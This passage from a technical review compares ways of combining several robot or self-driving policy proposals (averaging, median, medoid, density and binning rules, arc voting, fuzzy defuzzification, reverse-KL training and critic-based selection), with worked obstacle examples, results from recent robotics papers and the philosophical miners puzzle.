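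On average, 97.6% of a policy's runs went in the same direction, and eight of the ten policies never used the other direction. The favoured direction differed between policies, so the task's shape did not favour one. The block still covered about 95% of its target. These results are relevant to Pan and colleagues' observation that every draw went to the same side on the T-shape's axis of symmetry, because they show that a diffusion policy can drop a direction even when the demonstrations are evenly split.

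To find out whether the method or the training was at fault, they calculated an ideal network's output directly from the demonstrations and sampled from it with the same procedure. The ideal network used both directions about equally. From the same 256 noise inputs, its samples matched 174 different demonstrated action sequences, while the trained policies' samples matched fewer than three on average. They also varied the noisy input along the line from one direction's typical action to the other's and measured how far each network's prediction moved. At the noise level where the two directions begin to separate, the ideal prediction moved by 4.29 and the trained one by 0.24.

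Their explanation starts from the early averaging described above. Ordinary training pairs every action with random noise, so at the high noise levels where sampling starts, similar inputs have conflicting targets and the correct output is their average. The network has to learn exactly how that average splits into separate actions as the noise falls. If it learns too weak a split, small random variations in training push nearly every sample toward the same action. Such a policy averages during sampling, but its final action is valid.

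To fix this, their method draws one noise sample per action in each batch of demonstrations and pairs them so that the total distance is as small as possible. In the obstacle example, positive noise would mostly be paired with steering right and negative noise with steering left, so the targets would no longer conflict. The sampling procedure and the network stay the same. The table compares ordinary training with this matching. Success for Push-T is the share of the target that the block covers, and the last two tasks used a real humanoid robot.

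| Task | Valid ways | Share of least-used way, ordinary | Share of least-used way, matched | Success, ordinary | Success, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2 | 2.4% | 35.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stack blocks | 2 | 3.3% | 20.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Place bread | 2 | 4.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Place shoe | 4 | 0% | 16.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Rotate QR code | 4 | 0% | 11.1% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
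| Fruit to plate | 2 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Can to bin | 2 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

Matching restored every missing way of doing the task, but success fell in five of the seven tasks and rose only trivially in Push-T. Each fall amounts to only a few trials, and the humanoid results come from one trained policy per method, but the direction is consistent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in the four-way tasks mainly to the restored behaviours, which the policies had not yet learned well. In the QR code task, the restored way succeeded only 40% of the time, compared with 58% to 88% for the other three. It also matters when training switches to matching. In Push-T, matching from the start lowered coverage to 90.3%, and switching to it late left 77% of runs going in one direction.

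On this evidence, a policy that drops a route does no worse than one that keeps them all, as long as the remaining route stays open. Zhang and colleagues plausibly argue that variety helps when something blocks the usual route, but they ran each task with every route open. A developer who expects blocked routes has a reason to accept the drawbacks of keeping several, but may otherwise reasonably leave the policy with one.

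Losing a route is a bigger problem when several policies act together. Each of the ten Push-T policies was nearly deterministic, but they did not all go the same way. If each direction is equally likely, five policies will all choose the same one in only 1 of 16 ensembles on average. In the other 15, averaging their actions mixes the two directions, and so does adding their scores, since each policy has practically a single peak. Picking one policy at random for the whole run avoids the compromise and restores the variety that each policy lost.

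### One bell curve at each step, two routes over time

A policy can take two routes even if its action distribution has only one peak in every situation. Saied and colleagues illustrate this with a point that moves across a plane towards a goal, with a round obstacle of radius 0.5 in the way. Each move is drawn from a single bell curve whose centre depends only on the point's current position. All 128 simulated runs started from the same place, 3 units in front of the obstacle's centre, and some passed it on one side and some on the other.

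The rule works by amplifying random sideways offsets. Near the centre line, it multiplies any offset by about 1.7 at each step, and the random part of each move has a sideways standard deviation of 0.035. After four steps the typical offset is already about 0.2, and the rule then carries the point further out on whichever side it is on. The point needs about 31 steps to reach the obstacle, so it has time to get clear. Going straight ahead, which is the average of the two routes, is harmless at the start and a good first move.

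The rule fails without that distance. A point that starts on the centre line, 0.1 in front of the obstacle, enters it within two steps. By then its typical sideways offset is about 0.07, but it would need about 0.24 to avoid the obstacle. A single bell curve is therefore enough when the machine can delay its choice, but separate peaks are needed when an obstacle appears suddenly.

The action distributions of large robot policies may already be close to single-peaked in most situations. Saied and colleagues fitted bell curves to the movements that the Xiaomi and GR00T flow policies generate in 300 fixed situations each. The typical error for Xiaomi was about what random sampling alone would produce, and for GR00T it was somewhat larger. They then replaced the last layer of each policy with one that outputs a bell curve directly. Success on the 50 household tasks went from 58.2% to 57.6% for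 Xiaomi and from 23.1% to 21.9% for GR00T. It's unclear from the fit whether the demonstrators mostly agreed in those situations or the policies had dropped the alternatives.

In the bell-curve versions, drawing an action succeeded more often than executing the mean, by 1.0 percentage point for Xiaomi and 2.2 points for GR00T, over 2,500 runs of each. With the new layer fitted to four times as much data, the differences were 1.3 and 1.2 points. Only the 2.2-point difference had a 95% interval that excluded zero. On tasks like these, the choice between drawing and averaging matters little, whereas in the obstacle example it decides whether the machine crashes.

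Some variety remained after the change. In a task of packing two identical lunches, the bell-curve version of the Xiaomi policy succeeded in three of 32 attempts from the same starting scene and moved the food in two different orders. The policy also draws its on-or-off commands at random, so the random movements may not be what caused the different orders. In six scenes that Saied and colleagues had picked while looking for variety, the bell-curve version varied less than the original in which object it moved first. In one of them, the original policy began with a chicken drumstick in four of 32 attempts, while the bell-curve version began with the vegetable every time.

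## Choosing the densest cluster or the majority

A random draw ignores how many actors agree. If four actors steer right and one steers hard left, the one steering left is probably wrong, and a rule that follows the majority would reject its action. For continuous actions, the designer first has to decide how close two proposals must be to count as agreeing.

### Five rules on five proposals

*Ensembles for Continuous Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (Duell and Udluft) describes three rules for continuous actions and also lists the mean and the component-wise median.

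Binning cuts the range of each command into equal intervals and counts the proposals in each. The machine carries out either the mean of the proposals in the fullest bin or that bin's centre. With eight bins between −1 and 1, the three right-hand steering commands fall between 0.5 and 0.75 and win by three votes to two. Their mean is 0.60 and the bin's centre is 0.625. With ten bins, a boundary at 0.6 separates the command of 0.55 from the other two. The bin from 0.6 to 0.8 still wins with two votes, but only because another boundary also splits the left-hand pair. Its centre, 0.70, has a value of 0.80.

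The density rule has no boundaries. It gives each proposal a score that grows with the number of others nearby:

$$d_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a_i-a_j\rVert^2}{r^2}\right)$$

Each proposal gets 1 point for itself and up to 1 for each neighbour, depending on how near the neighbour is relative to the width r. The machine uses the proposal with the highest score. With r = 0.1, the command 0.60 scores 2.56, its two neighbours 2.15 each and the left-hand pair 1.85 each, so the machine steers at 0.60.

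The "data center" rule, the outlier rule from Oliveira and Caarls' tests, needs no width. It repeatedly discards the proposal furthest from the mean until two are left, then averages those two or picks one at random. In the example, the first mean is 0.12, so the rule discards −0.62. The mean of the rest is 0.305, so it discards −0.58. The mean is then 0.60, and the rule discards either 0.55 or 0.65, which are equally far from it. Averaging the last two proposals gives 0.575 or 0.625, both with a value of 0.99.

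The median is the middle proposal, here 0.55, with a value of 0.95. For several commands, the component-wise median takes the middle value of each command separately. The medoid is the proposal with the smallest total distance to all the others:

$$a_{\text{medoid}} = \arg\min_{a_i} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert a_i - a_j\rVert$$

The total distance is 2.45 for 0.55 and 2.50 for 0.60, so the medoid is also 0.55. With one command and an odd number of actors, the two rules always agree. Both tend towards the side of the majority nearest the minority, because actions there are closer to the left-hand pair.

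When the actors all favor the same action and their proposals differ only by noise, these rules should do almost as well as averaging. In the single-gap example, the median of five proposals has an expected value of about 0.94, compared with 0.96 for their mean.

### How each rule breaks

The rules produce different commands when the proposals split in less convenient ways. The table lists each rule's command for four sets of proposals, or both possible commands where a tie leaves two.

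| Proposals | Mean | Median | Medoid | Density, r = 0.1 | Data center | Eight bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.62, −0.58, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.575 or 0.625 | 0.60 |
| −0.62, −0.58, 0.55, 0.65 | 0 | −0.015 | −0.58 or 0.55 | −0.62 or −0.58 | −0.60 | −0.60 or 0.60 |
| −0.6, −0.6, 0, 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 or 0.6 | −0.6 or 0.6 | −0.6 or 0.6 |
| −0.6, −0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.5 or 0.7 | −0.6 |

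The median is safe when most actors agree. If more than half of them propose commands in some range, the median has to fall in that range too. An even split has no such majority, and the usual convention of taking the point halfway between the two middle proposals steers at the obstacle. (The median voter theorem gives the median a special standing in voting theory, but under an assumption that the obstacle example breaks.)

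With three or more commands, the component-wise median can do worse than the mean. Suppose three actors propose (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two of the three values for each command are zero, so the median is (0, 0, 0). This lies outside the convex hull of the proposals, the smallest convex set that contains them, because the components of every blend of the three add up to 1. If a manoeuvre succeeds whenever the three commands add up to at least 0.9, all three proposals and their mean succeed, but the median fails. The component-wise median can therefore fail even when the set of good actions is convex, which is enough to make averaging safe. With one or two commands, the component-wise median always stays inside the hull.

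The medoid is always an action that some actor proposed, but that actor can be the faulty one. In the third row of the table, two actors go left, two go right and one steers straight at the obstacle. The medoid is the faulty proposal because it lies between the two camps, so its total distance to the others is 2.4, against 3.0 for each of the good ones. The data center rule avoids this because once it discards a proposal from one side, the other side has more proposals and the mean moves that way. The rule fails when there are only two actors and they disagree, because it has nothing to discard. It also fails with proposals of −0.6, 0 and 0.6, where it keeps the faulty proposal and one good one. Their average, 0.3 to one side, has a value of 0.14.

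Binning fails when one bin includes steering angles for passing the obstacle on either side. When the obstacle is some distance away, the vehicle can pass it with smaller steering angles, such as −0.3 and 0.3. Three equal bins between −1 and 1 would put all of these proposals in the middle bin, and both the mean of the proposals and the centre of the bin steer the vehicle into the obstacle. Smaller bins avoid this but separate similar proposals, and do so more often as the number of commands grows. If two proposals differ by a tenth of a bin's width in each command and the boundaries fall at random, they share a bin about 90% of the time with one command but only 17% of the time with the 17 commands of the simulated humanoid.

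Under the density rule, a tight minority can beat a looser majority. In the last row, two actors propose exactly −0.6 and score 2 each, while the middle one of the three on the right scores only 1.04. The three on the right win once r is larger than about 0.24. The left-hand gap is just as good here, so the machine still gets through when the rule picks the pair. The result is more worrying if the two actors agree because they share most of their training, since their agreement is then weak evidence that they are right.

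Making r very large creates a different problem. When r is much larger than the distances between proposals, each term of the score is close to 1 minus the squared distance over r², and so

$$d_i \approx n - \frac{1}{r^2}\sum_j \lVert a_i-a_j\rVert^2 = \text{constant} - \frac{n}{r^2}\,\lVert a_i-\bar a\rVert^2$$

The rule then picks whichever proposal lies nearest the mean. In the third row it switches to the faulty actor when r exceeds about 0.58. At the other extreme, r = 0.001, the value that Duell and Udluft report for commands scaled to between −1 and 1, all five steering proposals score almost exactly 1 and the rule can't choose between them. That value may have worked for Duell and Udluft because many members proposed commands at the limit of the allowed range, where their proposals coincide. A designer has to set r between the usual error within one group and the distance between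 groups, and so needs to know roughly what both are.

None of these rules tests whether an action works. If three of five actors make the same mistake and steer into a parked car, any rule that follows the majority will choose that action too. The chosen action also jumps when a three-to-two split reverses, so a machine that takes a new vote at every step can alternate between routes.

### Tests against the mean and a single draw

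Duell and Udluft studied unreliable training. They worked with controllers for gas turbines, where a bad policy can damage the hardware and engineers can't test candidates on the real machine. Their learning method produced policies that kept getting better and worse however long training lasted. They ran it 25 times for 2,500 passes on two simulated problems and saved the policy after every pass. The problems were swinging a pole upright with a motor and adjusting a turbine's combustion with two commands to limit humming and emissions without overheating.

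They then built 500 ensembles of 25 members each. The first took the policy saved after pass 2,000 from every run, the next took those from pass 2,001, and so on. Under the density rule, all the turbine ensembles performed reliably, while single policies varied widely. Every pole ensemble swung the pole up, though a few did so late or unsteadily. They plot results only for the density rule, but report that all the methods they tested, including the mean, gave comparable results.

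That result is consistent with actors that mostly agree apart from errors, in which case the choice of rule matters little. It isn't strong evidence that the rules are equivalent in other cases. The 500 ensembles are also far from independent, because neighbouring ones share nearly all of their 25 policies.

More recent work applies the same rules to many samples from one policy. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Rodríguez-Vidal, Porres and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion policy that outputs throttle, steering and brake directly. At every step, the policy draws ten candidate actions and carries out the medoid, with distance measured as the average absolute difference over the three commands. On Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test, it scored 70.14 with a single draw and 77.90 with the medoid. The same network trained to output one deterministic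 action scored 67.45, so selecting the medoid improved the score more than switching to diffusion did.

They also looked at ten sampled decisions in detail. Some candidates pressed the throttle and others the brake, and both the mean and the median fell between the two, so the car would coast. This is the obstacle problem applied to throttle and brake. On a smaller set of development routes, with three runs per method, the mean still scored higher (78.32) than a single draw (75.23), though lower than the medoid (82.88). Averaging presumably helped by cancelling noise in the many moments when the candidates agreed.

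Keeping throttle and brake apart may not explain much of the medoid's lead over averaging. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues added randomness to the deterministic network with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network for each candidate. The candidates hardly differed in braking, with an average range of 0.008 over ten candidates, against 0.142 for diffusion. Selecting the medoid still scored 71.24, against 62.76 for averaging and 59.13 for a single draw. With so little disagreement over the brake, the likelier explanation is that the medoid ignores stray candidates, which shift a mean. All three methods scored below the network without dropout, which scored 74.99.

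The test with different numbers of candidates gives a rough idea of the noise in these scores. Two candidates are equally far from each other, so picking the medoid amounts to a random draw, yet it scored 75.68, against 74.93 for one candidate. The score then rose steadily to 82.88 at ten candidates and dipped to 81.97 at twelve. They chose ten because it scored best on these routes, so the 7.76-point gain on the larger test is the safer figure, although they report it without a measure of spread and did not test the mean there.

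*KDPE* (Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues, 2025) applies the density rule to a robot arm. The system draws 100 action chunks from a diffusion policy, compares only the last action the robot would carry out from each, and follows the chunk whose last such action has the most neighbours. Each action consists of the hand's position, its orientation and how far the gripper is open, so the rule needs a separate width for each, and it measures differences in orientation as angles of rotation. With the paper's settings, moving the hand by 0.1 in position reduces the score as much as turning it by 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. Such choices determine which proposals count as neighbours. The medoid has the same difficulty with a car, because its distance counts a difference of 0.1 in steering the same as 0.1 in throttle, although the steering difference may matter far more at speed.

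They tested ten simulated task settings with 100 attempts each. The density rule raised average success from 84.9% to 88.2% with one type of network and from 79.3% to 81.2% with another. Chance could easily explain the second gain, and less easily the first. The largest improvement, from 62% to 76%, came on Tool-Hang, which requires high precision. To check whether rare samples lower success, they also had the robot follow the chunk whose last action had the fewest neighbours. Success on Tool-Hang fell to 7%, and the averages over all ten settings fell to about 71%.

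Scoring whole chunks instead of their last actions gave no gain. Rosasco and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of dimensions, which leaves 100 samples too sparse to show where they cluster. On a real arm, the density rule succeeded more often in all four experiments, but only by one to three attempts. The task closest to a choice between routes was sorting two cubes, because the demonstrators had picked them up in random order. The rule succeeded 44 times in 100 on that task, against 41 for a single draw.

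Neither the simulated nor the real tests included the mean of the sampled actions. Pan and colleagues averaged 64 sampled actions on Tool-Hang and scored four points lower than with a single sample, whereas the density rule gained fourteen points. The two studies used different policies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In *Is the Future Compatible?*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) directly compared picking one candidate action with averaging the candidates. They studied world action models, which predict a robot's next actions together with the camera images that should follow. For each decision they drew eight candidates, averaged the predicted futures, and carried out the action of the candidate whose future was closest to that average. They call this winner-takes-all. The alternative was to average the actions, with more weight on candidates whose futures were closer to the average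 future.

| System and test | One draw | Mean of actions | One candidate chosen by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving policy, development routes (score) | 75.2 | 78.3 | 82.9 |
| Driving policy, Bench2Drive (score) | 70.1 | not run | 77.9 |
| Diffusion policy, first network (success) | 84.9% | not run | 88.2% |
| Diffusion policy, second network (success) | 79.3% | not run | 81.2% |
| Cosmos-Policy, 24 kitchen tasks (success) | 66.6% | 64.9% (weighted) | 67.3% |
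| LingBot-VA, two-armed tasks (success) | 90.2% | 86.4% (weighted) | 93.0% |

For both models that Ruan and colleagues tested, averaging did worse than making no selection. On the kitchen tasks, with 1,200 attempts per method, the differences are small enough to be chance. On the two-armed tasks, the 6.6-point gap between averaging and choosing is too large to be chance, even with only ten attempts per task. For the kitchen model, choosing by agreement did as well as choosing with the model's own learned value estimate, which reached 67.4%.

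They give two reasons why averaging might hurt: different candidates may approach an object from different directions, and the arithmetic mean of rotations isn't generally a sensible rotation. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, though a version that averaged the rotations correctly would have shown how much of the loss came from conflicting plans. Their own rule also uses a mean, but only as a reference point. If the predicted futures split into two groups, the average future lies between them, and the rule could favour a stray candidate near the middle, as the medoid does in the third row of the earlier table.

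### Voting over steering arcs

Roboticists faced this problem long before learned policies could produce a hundred candidate actions. *DAMN* (Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation; Rosenblatt, 1997) describes an architecture for mobile robots in which separate modules, called behaviours, vote on each possible action. An arbiter then picks the action that best satisfies the behaviours "without the need to average commands".

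For steering, the system offers a fixed set of arcs, from hard left to hard right. Each behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles or heading for a goal, gives every arc a vote between −1 and +1. The arbiter adds up the votes, weighted by behaviour, and takes the arc with the highest total. Suppose the obstacle behaviour has weight 0.75 and votes +1 for the arcs at −0.6 (left) and 0.6 (right) and −1 for straight ahead. The goal is ahead and slightly to the right, so the goal behaviour, with weight 0.25, votes +1 for straight ahead, 0.4 for the right arc and 0.2 for the left. The right arc has the highest total, 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the left arc and −0.50 for straight ahead.

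The goal behaviour's favourite command was the one that hits the obstacle. A rule that used only each behaviour's favourite would miss that the goal behaviour had an acceptable second choice and that the obstacle behaviour voted against the middle. Votes on every arc give the arbiter both facts, much as Trautman's method keeps all the safe paths under consideration.

Voting on arcs can still return a compromise. Each behaviour spreads its votes in a bell curve around its preferred turn, so neighbouring arcs get some support. Two equal bell curves merge into a single peak at the midpoint whenever their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. This is useful when the behaviours favour slightly different turns. With centres at −0.6 and 0.6, they merge only if the standard deviation is 0.6 or more, and then an obstacle behaviour has to vote against the middle to prevent a collision.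 To avoid jerky steering, the arbiter also smooths the totals and interpolates between neighbouring arcs, but this moves the command only slightly from the winning arc. Behaviours in *DAMN* can also rate how useful possible states of the world would be, instead of voting for actions.

Fuzzy control, which replaces yes-or-no conditions with degrees between 0 and 1, has the same problem. In *A Fuzzy Logic Based Robot Navigation System*, Yen and Pfluger give each direction one degree for how desirable it is and another for how far the sensors allow it. The controller takes the smaller of the two at each direction, then turns the resulting curve into a single steering command. The standard way is to use the curve's centroid, its average direction weighted by height. With an obstacle ahead, the curve has two separate regions, and the centroid can land between them. If the region around −0.6 has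 40% of the area and the one around 0.6 has 60%, the centroid is 0.12, the same as the mean of the five proposals.

To fix this, they divide the curve into regions and use the centroid of the largest one, which is 0.6 here. This is similar to taking the mean of the fullest bin, but the regions follow the shape of the curve, so no boundary can split a group or merge two. They show simulated robots following paths around unplanned obstacles but give no success rates.

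Pfluger, Yen and Langari claim in *A defuzzification strategy for a fuzzy logic controller employing prohibitive information* (1992) that their method makes the best choice among several and also avoids abrupt transitions. In the obstacle example it can't do both. As the vehicle drifts left, the left-hand region grows until it overtakes the right-hand one, and the command jumps from 0.6 to −0.6. Any setting that smoothed out that jump would have to steer through the directions in between. The centroid does move smoothly within one region, which is probably where the method improves on taking the highest point.

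### Training a policy to settle on one peak

A designer can also make the choice of peak during training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, is not symmetric, and its two directions treat conflicting demonstrations differently. Let p be the distribution of good actions in a situation and π the policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)=E_{a\sim p}\!\left[\log\frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)}\right] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=E_{a\sim \pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}\right]$$

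The forward divergence, on the left, averages over the good actions and becomes very large if the policy gives any of them almost no probability. Fitting a policy to demonstrations by maximum likelihood minimises the forward divergence. The reverse divergence, on the right, averages over the policy's actions and becomes very large if the policy often does something that p makes improbable. It can stay small even if the policy ignores some of the good actions.

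Suppose p consists of two equally likely bell curves centered at −0.6 and 0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the policy can represent only one bell curve.

| Policy | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 0, standard deviation 0.60 | 1.8 | 27 |
| Centre 0.6, standard deviation 0.05 | 143 | 0.69 |

The forward divergence is lower for the broad curve centred on the obstacle. The reverse divergence is lower for the narrow curve in the right-hand gap, and would be just as low for one in the left-hand gap, so researchers call it mode-seeking. Its remaining value of 0.69 is log 2, because the narrow curve leaves out half of the good actions. If p put 60% of its probability on the right, the reverse divergence would be 0.51 for a curve on the right and 0.92 for one on the left. It is therefore lowest at the more common choice, but training moves in small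 steps and can stay at the less common one if it gets there first.

The catch is that the reverse divergence requires p(a) for whatever action the policy tries. Demonstrations are only samples from p, so they don't supply this for an action that nobody demonstrated. A developer has to train a second model to estimate it. In reinforcement learning, a critic can take that role. If p(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/α), where α is a positive constant, then

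$$-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=E_{a\sim\pi}[Q(a)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\text{constant}$$

where H is the entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. Minimising the reverse divergence is therefore the same as maximising expected value with a bonus for randomness. SAC, the single-actor method in the comparison with SEERL, trains its actor this way. Such an actor tends to end up on one side of the obstacle, provided that the critic is right about the middle.

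## Scoring actions by value, and compromises nobody proposed

The median, the medoid and the density rule use only each actor's preferred action. A designer who also has a critic for each actor can look for the action with the highest average value, which may be one that no actor proposed.

### Average best action, or best average value

Give each actor i its own value function Q_i, and let its proposal be the action that Q_i rates highest. The averaging can then happen at two different points:

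$$\bar a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\arg\max_a Q_i(a) \qquad\qquad \hat a = \arg\max_a\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(a)$$

The formula on the left averages the critics' best actions, while the one on the right finds the action with the highest average value across the critics.

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle with a gap on each side. Actor A's sensors show a cyclist in the right-hand gap, and actor B's show one in the left-hand gap. So at least one actor proposes a gap that the other's sensors show to be blocked, and the designer has no reason to trust either actor more. Passing without delay is worth 10, stopping in time 8, and hitting somebody 0.

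| Action | Value for actor A | Value for actor B | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Brake | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Steer right | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Braking has the best average value. A random draw between the two favourites gives left or right, with an average value of 5. A vote over favourites ties, with one vote each. Averaging the two steering angles means driving straight ahead at unchanged speed and hitting the obstacle.

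If either A's or B's readings are correct, and A's are correct with probability p, then steering left is worth 10p, steering right 10(1 − p) and braking 8. Braking is best when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. With three actors like A and two like B, a majority vote would choose left, but the average values are 6 for left, 4 for right and 8 for braking. Left has the highest average value only when more than four in five actors agree with A.

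Braking is a compromise between the critics' values, though it doesn't lie between the two steering commands, −0.6 and 0.6, and can't be inferred from them. The same two proposals can also arise when the midpoint is right. If the obstacle is a shallow pothole, driving over it might have a value of 8 for both actors, and going straight would then have the highest average value.

Knowing each actor's full ranking wouldn't be enough. Suppose a lorry is following closely, so braking is worth only 4. A still ranks the actions left, brake, right, and B still ranks them in reverse, but now either swerve beats braking by 5 to 4.

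### The miners puzzle

A case from philosophy has the same structure. Floodwater threatens ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. They have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, while blocking the other sends all the water to the miners and drowns them. If the rescuers block neither, both shafts fill halfway and one miner drowns. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) takes the example from an unpublished paper by Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980).

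If the two shafts are equally likely, blocking one saves five miners on average, while leaving both open saves nine for certain. Leaving both open is the best choice unless one shaft is more than 90% likely to hold the miners, even though the rescuers know that blocking the right shaft would save all ten. If the rescuers have two advisers, one sure of shaft A and the other sure of shaft B, each proposes blocking a different shaft. Choosing one proposal at random drowns all ten miners half the time, and a vote ties. Neither method can select leaving both shafts open, because neither adviser proposes it.

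The case is a puzzle because a natural argument leads to the wrong answer. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A. If they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. Kolodny and MacFarlane accept both conditionals but deny that modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", is always valid. Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, keeps the rule and rejects the conditionals. He argues that if the miners are in A, blocking A would turn out best, but the rescuers still ought not to do it because, on their evidence, it is an irresponsible risk. Both sides agree that the rescuers should block neither shaft. A designer makes the same mistake by reasoning that one of the actors must be right, so the machine should do what one of them proposes.

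Kolodny and MacFarlane also cite the philosopher Allan Gibbard for the point that a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to decide what to do. A driver shouldn't speed through a blind country crossing even if there is very probably no car coming. If the hazard were a mud puddle, speeding could be acceptable, although the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes would be the same.

In the original puzzle, the good option happens to be halfway. Blocking neither shaft splits the water evenly, and a half-filled shaft kills one miner while a full one kills all ten. Kolodny and MacFarlane describe a variant with the same three options but different consequences. An adviser knows that leaving both shafts open would make a clay wall collapse, sealing off A and flooding B. If the rescuers block A, the sandbags eventually give way and the water splits evenly. Blocking A now saves nine miners for certain,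 and blocking neither is a gamble with all ten lives.

### Choosing among proposals with a critic

Real systems collect a short list of candidate actions, usually one from each actor or several draws from one policy. They score each candidate with one or more learned critics, averaging the scores if there are several critics, and carry out the candidate with the highest score. If the scores are right, this is at least as good as a random draw from the list, because the highest value can't be below the average. In the five-actor example, this method picks 0.60. A designer can also add the plain mean to the list. The mean will often score highest when there is a single gap, but in the obstacle example its value of 0.006 rules it out.

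*ACE* (Zhang, Chen and Yao, 2018) trained five actors with one shared critic. An actor that learns by following the critic's gradient can get stuck at a local maximum, and five actors with different starting points are more likely to include one that reaches the highest value. At each step, every actor proposes an action, and the system takes the one the critic scores highest. The score includes the action's predicted reward plus the value of the best proposal in the predicted next state.

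Zhang, Chen and Yao tested the method on twelve simulated tasks, with five runs each. Without the look-ahead, the five actors beat a single actor on six tasks, lost on three and tied on three. Doubling the width of the single actor's network helped on only one task, so extra size alone doesn't explain the wins. The look-ahead improved results further on nine tasks. On a simulated running robot, the score was 703 for one actor, 812 for five and 1,667 for five with the look-ahead. These are the best scores reached at any point in training, a measure that favors methods whose results fluctuate. They didn't compare their rule with averaging the five actions. Januszewski and colleagues did make that comparison for their own ensemble, with mixed results.

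A selector like this can only return an action from its list of candidates. If A and B each train against their own critic, the candidates are left and right, and the critics never score braking. If both actors train against the average of the two critics, braking is the highest peak of the averaged value, and an actor that starts near it can climb to it and propose braking as a third option.

### Scoring several draws from one robot policy

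Recent work more often scores actions sampled from a single large policy. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) kept a pretrained robot policy fixed, recorded its attempts at each task and labelled each one a success or a failure. They then trained a small network on these records to predict, from the current camera views, the recent steps and a proposed action chunk, whether the attempt will succeed. At each decision, the policy samples two chunks and the robot carries out the first eight actions of the higher-scoring one.

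On four simulated tasks, with 600 attempts per method, success was 78.8% with a single draw and 82.3% with the action chosen from two draws. Picking one of the two at random is statistically equivalent to a single draw but scored 77.5%, so that 1.3-point difference is noise, and the 3.5-point gain could be partly noise too. The result on a real arm is much stronger: successes rose from 67 to 101 in 150 attempts over three tasks (44.7% to 67.3%), a gap that chance would produce only about once in 8,000 comparisons. The gain was clear on two of the tasks but not on the third, taking a cube out of a drawer, where successes rose from 19 to 26 in 50 attempts.

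In the attempts that Hsieh and colleagues inspected, the unaided policy sometimes closed the gripper before reaching the object, while the version with the selector kept approaching. So at least part of the gain came from rejecting bad samples rather than choosing between two good routes. The researchers also had the general-purpose models GPT-5 and GPT-6 choose between the same kind of candidates. Neither did better on average than the small network, and GPT-6 raised the typical time per decision from 0.7 seconds to 7.4.

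Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, score up to 64 draws but then average them, weighting each in proportion to exp(Q/λ), where Q is its value. They report λ = 1 and a critic whose output runs from 0 to 1, so the best draw can count at most 2.7 times as much as the worst, and the result is close to a plain mean. On the five steering commands, this weighted average would be 0.11, which has a value of 0.005.

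Yet averaging did better in their tests than choosing one candidate. Over ten rounds, they trained the critic on the robot's own successes and failures but left the policy unchanged. On ten long LIBERO tasks, the weighted average then succeeded in 99% of attempts, against 95% for the top-scored candidate, a difference of eight attempts in 200. Giridhar and colleagues argue that the draws cover distinct modes. If they often covered several modes, an average with such even weights would land between them. But Datres and colleagues counted barely more than one mode per state in LIBERO's demonstrations, so it is more likely that the candidates mostly agreed and averaging cancelled errors.

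The settings also make the robot results hard to explain. On a real two-armed robot, the policy with no critic succeeded 40% of the time at stacking cups and 25% at putting a card into a wallet. Adding the critic and the weighted average raised this to 65% and 40%. After five rounds of further training for the critic alone, success reached 90% and 80%. Nearly equal weights leave a critic little influence, so the weighting may have been sharper in practice than the reported settings would make it.

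### Errors that the maximum picks out

A critic learns from actions that have been tried, and its scores for other actions are guesses. Giridhar and colleagues saw this when they generated candidates by adding independent noise to every step of one plan. Success was 89.5%, no better than the 90% of the policy with no critic. They attribute this to jagged plans that lay outside the critic's training data and received spuriously high scores. With smoother noise, success with the same critic was 93%. *HCPG-Flow* (2026) reports that picking the sample with the highest learned value was not consistently better than taking a single sample. It instead scores candidates by simple geometry, such as whether the hand moves towards the object before contact and whether the object moves the right way afterwards.

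Taking the highest score makes these errors worse, because it favours candidates that the critic overrates. Suppose the critic correctly scores a right-hand steering command at 1.00. Its training data contain no examples of driving straight at an obstacle, so its score for a command that does this is the true value, about 0, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. One such candidate has a 2.3% chance of scoring above 1.00. If there are twenty and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one scores above 1.00 is 37%. Adding candidates is therefore riskier when they are unlike the training data.

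Averaging the scores of five critics would make such a win practically impossible if their errors were independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance with twenty candidates is still 9%. Critics trained on the same data probably lack examples of the same actions, so their errors are likely to be correlated.

A cautious designer might score each candidate by the lowest value any critic gives it. This rule also picks braking in the example, but it would do so even if every critic scored braking at only 1 and each swerve averaged 5. A car using it would stop whenever its critics disagreed about both gaps.

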